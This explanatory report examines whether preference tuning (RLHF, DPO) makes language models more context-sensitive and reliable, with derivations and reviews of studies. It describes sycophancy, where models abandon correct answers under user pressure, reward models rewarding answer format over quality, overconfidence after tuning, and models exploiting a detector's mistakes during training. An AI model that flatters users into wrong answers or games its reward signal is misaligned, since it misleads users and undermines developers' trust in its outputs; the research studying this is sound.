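# Does preference tuning make language models more sensitive to context and more reliable? The evidence

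## What preference tuning is, and how context sensitivity and reliability are measured

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from judgements, made by people or another model, about which of two answers to the same request is better. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time. The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT. A simpler version, direct preference optimization (DPO), appeared in 2023 and is now common in openly published models.

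Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes earlier training as what enables a model to answer questions, and RLHF as what makes the answers reliable, warm and engaging. This claim often comes with a looser one, that tuned models pick up on what a situation calls for. Researchers can test these claims only after they define the terms and find a way to separate the effects of preference tuning from those of adjacent training stages.

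### From raw text to chat model

Training begins with pretraining. The model works through a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the open model family that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. At each position it adjusts its internal numbers, its parameters, so as to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write this as making

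$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

as small as possible, averaged over the texts. Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token after the ones before it.

The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, even a question. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. But Tülu 3 had been through several kinds of further training, so the contrast isn't evidence for the effect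 of preference tuning in particular.

The first kind of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as imitation, in which a model can learn from examples of good summaries without anyone stating what makes a summary good.

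Preference tuning usually comes next. It works on whole answers rather than single tokens, and it includes examples of what to avoid. In OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, people compared the answers. Developers of open models now tend to have models compare them instead. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers used no judge. For each prompt, they took one answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the strong model's answer as preferred. If Olmo 3 Think flatters its users, human raters' preferences cannot be the direct cause, because no rater chose between those answers.

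Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs", and receives a fixed reward when the check succeeds. In its pure form, RLVR doesn't use anyone's preferences. The last stage of Olmo 3 combines checkable rewards with scores from a judge model, as did the last stage of DeepSeek R1, according to Lambert. A finished chat model is therefore poor evidence of what preference tuning does on its own.

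Training recipes have since changed. Lambert describes a pattern from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. He notes that the companies with the most complex systems no longer publish full details of their training. Evidence about individual training stages comes almost entirely from open model families such as Olmo and Tülu, most often from their smaller models.

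### The reward model, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write RLHF and DPO in one notation, which makes it easier to see how they relate. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). RLHF first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, with parameters $\phi$, that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number.

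The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying difference in quality:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently making this loss small:

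$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

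The second step trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to a whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second penalizes drift from the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model under training, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the model under training is 100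 times as likely to produce as the reference loses about 0.46 from its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

DPO rests on the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

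$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The best model's probabilities are the old ones shifted towards answers with higher reward. Suppose only two answers are possible, with old probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 2. The new probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.65 with $\beta = 1$, but with $\beta = 10$ they are about 0.77 and 0.23, close to the old ones.

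Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

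Here $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if less probable. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

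Both losses compare two answers to one prompt. Neither compares one answer under two prompts, which limits what the data can teach about context.

### When an answer should change

For example, a tester might ask a model for the most paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take in a day, then vary the prompt. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours, and less for some people.

If a nurse who mentions working on a surgical ward asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults, the limit is still 4 grams, but the answer should go further into exceptions, such as low body weight or liver disease, and can use clinical terms. If a nine-year-old asks, the adult limit is the same, but nearly everything else about a good answer changes. It should use short words, advise the child not to take tablets without a grown-up, and check whether somebody has already swallowed some.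 Sensible people could disagree about whether to give the child the figure at all, but a different figure would be wrong. If someone rewords the question as "max daily paracetamol for grown-ups?", nothing of substance should change. If someone writes, "I think it's 8 grams, right?", the answer should correct them and still give the limit as 4 grams.

Warranted sensitivity means that the answer changes when a relevant fact, request or circumstance changes, as with the extra detail for the nurse and the plain warning for the child. Unwarranted sensitivity means that the answer changes when only something irrelevant has changed, as when the model moves to 8 grams because the user guessed 8 grams, or gives a different limit after the question is reworded.

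The example also shows why nobody can sort prompts into relevant and irrelevant ones in advance. The user's age is relevant to the tone and the safety advice but not to the adult limit, so a test has to specify which feature of the answer it scores. A test that only recorded whether the text changed would count the child's answer and giving in to 8 grams as the same kind of event. A model that is more sensitive to context is therefore not necessarily better. A model that gave the nurse and the child identical text would show no unwarranted sensitivity, but it would also fail to adapt where it should.

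### Correctness, consistency and calibration

Reliability has three parts, and a model can improve on one while it gets worse on another.

Correctness is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer to equivalent prompts. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness: of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Confidence can come from the model's own words ("I'm 80% sure") or from the probability it gives to an answer, and these two readings need not agree. A common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

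$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group, $N$ the total, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of the group that is right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ its average confidence.

A hypothetical model is tested on 100 questions, each in two wordings. Before a round of training, it gets 70 right in each wording, gives matching answers to both wordings on 80 questions, and reports 70% confidence on every question. Afterwards, it gets 75 right in each wording, gives matching answers on 95 questions, and reports 95% confidence on every question. Correctness has risen by 5 percentage points and consistency by 15, but calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.20. Someone who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to look things up is now worse off.

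Conversely, a model can be consistent and well calibrated but useless. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always picks option B and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly consistent and perfectly calibrated, but is right no more often than chance.

### The behaviours that studies test

The table uses the paracetamol question to show what counts as the correct response for each behaviour.

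| Behaviour | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Following a supplied document | The prompt includes a ward protocol with a 3-gram limit for frail patients, and the user asks what the protocol allows | 3 grams, even though 4 is the more familiar figure |
| Reading implied meaning | "I've had eight 500 mg tablets today and my head still hurts" | Treat it as a question about taking more: no more today, and where to get help |
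| Resisting a wrong claim | "I'm sure the limit is 8 grams" | 4 grams, with a correction |
| Ignoring rewording | The same question in slang, or with a typing error | The same limit each time |
| Refusing only harmful requests | A parent asks what amount endangers a toddler; someone else asks how to poison a relative | Answer the parent, refuse the other |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | The standard limit, then a rare drug interaction | High confidence where the model is usually right, low where it is often wrong |

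Some of these behaviours conflict, so a high score on one is weak evidence about the rest. A model that used only the bare question in the prompt would do well at resisting wrong claims and ignoring rewording, but would fail on documents and implied meaning. A model that treated everything in the prompt as true would show the opposite pattern.

Resistance to wrong claims is the hardest quality to score fairly, because what a user says is sometimes good evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates changes of answer by their direction. Yang and colleagues asked each model 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical questions, and a second model marked the answers. A third model then wrote objections that grew in strength, from simple disagreement to an appeal to authority, a justification and finally a citation. The study focuses on "regressive"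 sycophancy, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues do not treat a "progressive" change, from wrong to right under pressure, as clearly an error. Because only a right first answer can change regressively, and different models get different questions right, each model's score is based on a somewhat different set of questions.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests each multiple-choice question with 81 prompts: one with the question alone, 40 that name the right option, and 40 that name a wrong option. Both sets of 40 use the same ways of naming an option. The prompts that name the right option are a control. If a model moves towards the named option about equally often whether that option is right or wrong, the model is following hints in general without weighing them.

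### Three ways to compare models, and what each holds fixed

The easiest comparison is between a released base model and the chat model that its developer built from it. This holds pretraining fixed but little else, so it cannot separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning and any RLVR. The prompts also have to differ, because a base model has no chat format. In their test of social flattery, Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain question-and-answer text to complete. In the mathematics and medical test, they also discarded responses in which a model went on to generate its own questions, so the remaining answers may not be typical of the base model.

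Comparing checkpoints saved after each training stage of one model isolates the effect of preference tuning better than comparing a base model with its chat version. The 2026 sycophancy study with 81 prompts per question has such checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, but only base-and-chat pairs for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The SFT and DPO checkpoints share the same pretraining, SFT and chat format, but differ in the data they were trained on. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the stages for a small OLMo 2 model, each of which starts from the previous stage's checkpoint and uses a new dataset.

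In Tülu 3, differences in training data make the effect of the preference objective hard to isolate. The SFT stage drew on 939,344 prompts and the DPO stage on a pool of 425,145. About 65,000 of the DPO prompts, which SFT never used, combine ordinary requests with formatting constraints from the taxonomy behind IFEval, a standard test of following precise instructions. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model, the IFEval score rose from 72.8 to 81.1, while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2. Some of the IFEval gain may come from learning by comparison and some from extra practice on the kinds of constraint in the test, but comparing the two checkpoints alone cannot show how much each contributed. Lambert and colleagues held out a second set of tests during development, which guards against tuning the recipe to the test but does not separate the effect of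 the data from that of the training objective.

Checkpoint names can also mislead. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, not the base model. Any change between the base model and "Instruct SFT" therefore reflects two rounds of SFT, one of them on long chains of reasoning.

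The cleanest design trains copies of one model with different objectives on material that is as similar as possible. Ettinger and colleagues report such a comparison for a reasoning model that had already been through SFT. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but DPO improved it on a wide range of tests when Qwen3 32B's answers were the preferred half of each pair and the weak model's answers were the rejected half. The starting model and the source of the good answers were the same, so the objective is the most likely cause of the difference. The comparison isn't quite pure, since DPO also had the rejected answers to learn from, but every preference method needs rejected answers, so it seems fair to count them as part of the treatment.

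The same design can hold the objective fixed and vary the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It trains two copies of the SFT checkpoint with DPO, one on pairs judged by a GPT model and the other on pairs from a strong and a weak model. The first copy agreed sycophantically less often than the second. Both copies were preference-tuned, so a result from one preference dataset may not hold for another.

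## What the training signal can teach a model about context

### From reward to probability

The exact solution on which DPO rests takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The RLHF objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine:

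$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same whatever $\pi$ is, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the objective peaks there. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds between any two answers $a$ and $b$ by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and $\beta$:

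$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \cdot e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a user is sure that the daily limit for paracetamol is 8 grams. The reference model agrees with probability 0.3 and gives the correct limit of 4 grams with probability 0.7, so the odds of the wrong answer are 0.43. Suppose also that the wrong answer's reward is 0.5 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that judges prefer it in 62% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^1 \approx 2.7$, which raises its probability to about 0.54. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$ and the probability rises to about 0.98, so the model gives the wrong answer far more often than judges prefer it.

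The same formula covers any behaviour that can be scored, such as agreeing with the user, using clinical terms or citing the ward protocol. Let $g(y)$ be the amount of the behaviour in answer $y$, and let $\eta = 1/\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards reward. Differentiating the average of $g$ under $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r)$$

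Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as a step towards their main result. On a given prompt, a behaviour keeps becoming more common as long as answers that show more of it tend to earn more reward. In the paracetamol example, the covariance is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the wrong answer. This is 0.105 at the start, 0.124 at $\beta = 0.5$ and only 0.008 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the wrong answer already has nearly all the probability.

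This result does not favour bad behaviour. If clinical terms earn reward when a nurse asks and lose it when a nine-year-old asks, tuning makes the model's answers to them differ more, which is warranted sensitivity. The effect depends on whether the reward gap between two answers changes with the context, and in the right direction.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. On each question it gives its favoured option a probability of 0.7, and that option is right on 70 questions, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the judges share the model's misconceptions as well as its knowledge, so the favoured option gets 0.5 more reward than the other on all 100 questions.

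The probability of the favoured option rises to 0.86 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.997 with $\beta = 0.1$. That option is still right on only 70 questions, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16 and 0.30 respectively. The same update rule also improves the answers that users see. An answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities was right 58% of the time before tuning and is right 70% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

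A sharper distribution would be justified if the factor $e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$ matched the strength of new evidence for $a$ over $b$. But the judges' choices determine the reward gap, and the developer chooses $\beta$ to control drift. The objective doesn't require the reward gap or $\beta$ to reflect the strength of that evidence. How much calibration real models lose has to be measured.

### One prompt per comparison

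Every comparison ranks two answers to the same prompt, so the training signal can teach a model about context only when changing the prompt changes how strongly one answer is preferred over the other.

If only medical staff asked about doses in a dataset, and the more technical answer always won, a reward model that ignored the prompt and rewarded clinical terms would fit the data perfectly. It would also push the language model to give the nine-year-old the answer meant for hospital staff. Ignoring the prompt worsens the fit only when the data include askers for whom the plain answer wins. Even then, the comparisons will usually involve other questions and answers, so the reward model has to infer from scattered cases how the asker affects which answer is better.

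Often the prompt doesn't identify the context at all. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that human annotators agree on as few as about 65% of comparisons, and attribute much of this to prompts that leave out who is asking and why. They treat a prompt as a partial description of an intent and split the error of a reward model accordingly. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate of it. If the real context is $c$ and the reward model in effect assumes $\hat c$, then

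$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

A reward model can misjudge the answers even when it has the right context, which is the error $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$. It can also judge them well for the wrong person. Suppose the technical answer is worth 1 more than the plain one to the nurse and 2 less to the child. A reward model that estimates both differences correctly but treats the child as a nurse is off by 3. Collecting more comparisons on the same bare prompts would not fix this second error, because the prompts don't include who is asking.

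### Reward models when context reverses the preference

To test whether reward models use the context they are given, Pitis and colleagues built pairs of examples with the same prompt and the same two answers, but with different contexts that reverse which answer is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about vitamins and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the one about sales is better for a student in a business competition. Without the context, no method can exceed 50% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and human checkers agreed with its labels on 97% of a sample where the context was a one-sentence criterion and 95% of a sample where it was a scenario.

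The table gives the share of the 1,000 test pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last column comes from a harsher test, which uses ordinary conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models. This test adds a request for bad examples and an instruction to rate poor answers higher, so a model that followed the instruction would agree with the users' votes much less than half the time.

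| Model | With a criterion | With a scenario | Agreement with votes when told to favour bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B (reward model) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM 7B (reward model) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (base, as judge) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (as judge) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (as judge) | 90.1% | 74.8% | 39.3% |
| Mistral RM after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.8% |

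The two ordinary reward models were not trained on these reversal pairs, yet they got most of them right when the context stated the criterion explicitly. So variation across prompts can teach a reward model a lot about context. Some of this ability probably comes from the underlying language model, since Llama 3 Instruct, which is not a reward model, did about as well when used as a judge. The gap between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 can't be attributed specifically to preference tuning, because Instruct also went through SFT.

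Accuracy falls by about 10 points or more when the reward model has to infer what the person needs from a scenario, even though Pitis and colleagues designed the pairs to be easy once the context is known. The "bad examples" instruction only reduced UltraRM's agreement with the votes from 77.1% to 71.9%. UltraRM had apparently learned what a good answer normally looks like, and it mostly kept preferring such answers when plainly asked for something else.

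Training directly on reversals helped a great deal. The near-perfect scores in the bottom row come from new prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote those in the same way as the training data. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test because it is held-out data that another group built. The retrained model improved less there, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Reward models look worse in the newest test. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then four versions of the request, each making a different answer the right one. For example, one task asks what armed robbery is. A request for a precise legal definition calls for the terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the chatty one. The best of 24 reward-model set-ups ranked 70% of pairs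 correctly, and none picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

Zhou and Li also scored answers with the DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B, treating it as an implicit reward model. It ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 62.7% for the separate reward model from the same family. After DPO training, the model's scores apparently only slightly favored answers whose style matched the request. The model may still write well for teenagers, since scoring an answer and producing one are separate skills. The answers and requests are synthetic, and nobody has checked whether a reward model that scores high on this test yields a better language model.

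### Reward models when only the wording changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite failure. They applied 28 edits to the items of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score a good answer above a bad one. The edits preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking. Some imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrase or speech recognition errors. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program. Most edits change the answers as well as the prompt, so this test is broader than rewording a question.

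All ten leading reward models lost accuracy when the items in RewardBench were edited. In the original mathematics items, the result is always in a box in the good answer and under a heading in the bad one. Swapping the two formats took one model from above 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at judging mathematics came from recognizing the format. Of the seven classifier-type models, the one that was most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

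Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model of their own in the standard way, and its accuracy on ordinary chat items fell from 93.6% to 78.3% under the edits. Paraphrase alone cost 5 points on chat and 11.8 on safety items. As a repair, they penalised the reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

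Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ the paraphrased answer and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. The average loss of accuracy on edited chat items shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the improvement extended to edits not included in training. But accuracy on unedited chat items fell by 3 points, and the repaired model did slightly worse than the standard one on safety items, even when they were edited. When the two reward models each selected the best of 64 answers or supplied data for further training, a model judge preferred the repaired model's results in up to 59% of cases.

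Accuracy figures like these may understate the problem for training, because accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, while the formula for the optimum also uses the size of the gap. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an edit that raises one answer's score by 0.2 relative to another's multiplies its odds against that answer by 7.4 at the optimum.

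RMGAP also tested the effect of wording by giving each request in three phrasings. Its most accurate reward model ranked the four answers in the same order across all three phrasings only 58% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter chat model, asked to rank all four answers at once, was almost exactly as accurate but kept the same order in only 16% of cases, so getting the context right and ignoring the phrasing are evidently different skills.

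### How biased comparisons could amplify sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues combine the fitted reward and the optimum in one argument about flattery. They consider prompts that convey a false belief and mark each answer as agreeing with the belief ($A = 1$) or not ($A = 0$). They assume unlimited comparison data, a reward function that can take any shape, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The formulas below use this report's $\beta$, which is the inverse of theirs.

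For a fixed reward $r$, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. Tuning makes agreement more likely on a prompt exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When $\beta$ is large, the push towards reward is weak, and agreement becomes more likely if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When $\beta$ is small, the push is strong, and a few answers with very high rewards can determine which kind becomes more likely. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while correcting answers earn 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Tuning then makes agreement more likely with $\beta = 10$ but less likely with $\beta = 1$.

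The change also scales with $p(1-p)$, so it is largest when the reference model gives the wrong answer a probability near 50%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is effectively protected, but this holds only when optimization is weak. With the 0.5 gap from the paracetamol example, a wrong answer that starts at 1% rises to only 2.7% at $\beta = 0.5$, but to 60% at $\beta = 0.1$.

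Next comes the question of where a reward for agreement would originate. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in average reward equals

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

with $y_1$ drawn from the agreeing answers and $y_0$ from the correcting ones. This is an average of log-odds, so it can have the opposite sign from a simple majority. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth is so fawning that it wins 1%, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09 and weak tuning reduces agreement. If the choices do not follow Bradley-Terry, $B$ has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the formula fits.

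Judges might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the false belief. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

### Tests of the theory and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues took general-knowledge questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they instructed a model to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, where the theory predicts that mild tuning with these reward models would make a model less sycophantic.

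The measured gap contains some noise. The instructions to agree and to correct produced different tones, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. One prompt also asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the predicted direction by drawing several answers from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it does show that gaps measured on staged answers carry over to another model's own answers. A copy of the SFT model tuned with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but this compares only one pair of checkpoints.

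The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

The optimum under this reward is the model closest to ordinary RLHF among all those that agree no more often than the reference does. In the paracetamol example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns the wrong answer's probability to its original 0.3. So the correction stops tuning from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the reference model already had.

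Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They acknowledge that it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Limiting the penalty to cases where the user is wrong is harder, because the developer needs to know which beliefs are false before training starts. Without that limit, the penalty would also punish the model for agreeing with a user who is right.

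### Where the theory runs out

Real training departs from these assumptions at each step. Developers stop after a limited amount of training, well before the model is guaranteed to reach the optimum, so the 0.98 in the example shows the direction in which training pushes the model, not the value to expect.

An ordinary reward model also depends on which answers the judges happened to compare, even if it has unlimited capacity. Two teams could therefore ask the same judges about different sets of answers, obtain different reward gaps, and end up with models that respond differently to the same context. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences, which should depend much less on the set of answers compared.

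The largest omission is how the model behaves on prompts that training never used. The optimum is derived separately for each prompt, as if the model kept an independent table of probabilities for each one. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so an update on the nurse's question also changes the answer to the child's. The objective does not constrain the answer to a prompt outside the training set, so any sensitivity to context there depends on how the network generalises.

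## Human ratings on held-out prompts, raters and reward models

The most direct way to test a tuned model on new prompts is to ask people which answers they prefer. Developers relied mainly on such ratings when they introduced preference tuning. But ratings measure approval, and people can approve of wrong answers.

### What a developer can hold out

Holding out prompts is the least demanding precaution. If a model has only learned good answers to particular requests, its win rate will drop on new ones. How new the test prompts are depends on how the developer splits the data. One customer may send fifty near-copies of the same request, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set.

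Ratings from people who did not supply the training data can show that a model has learned the tastes of those who did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in an earlier summarization project. The labellers liked summaries that copied from the text and gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. New prompts would not have exposed this, because the same labellers would have judged the new summaries by the same standard.

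A language model can learn to produce whatever its reward model overrates, so a rising score from that reward model is weak evidence of better answers. Scoring the answers with a held-out reward model trained on different comparisons can reveal this problem, because the two reward models shouldn't share all of their errors.

These precautions don't reveal mistakes that nearly all raters make. If a wrong answer convinces the training raters, new raters with the same information and the same few minutes will probably accept it too.

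### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They kept posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, and set aside about 5% for validation. They first trained the models to imitate these summaries (SFT), then collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

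Raters compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those from an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time, so size can't explain the RLHF model's advantage.

Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from length, because they had learned to write longer summaries within the limit. Correcting for length lowered their win rate against the authors' summaries by about 5 points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length accounted for roughly a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT.

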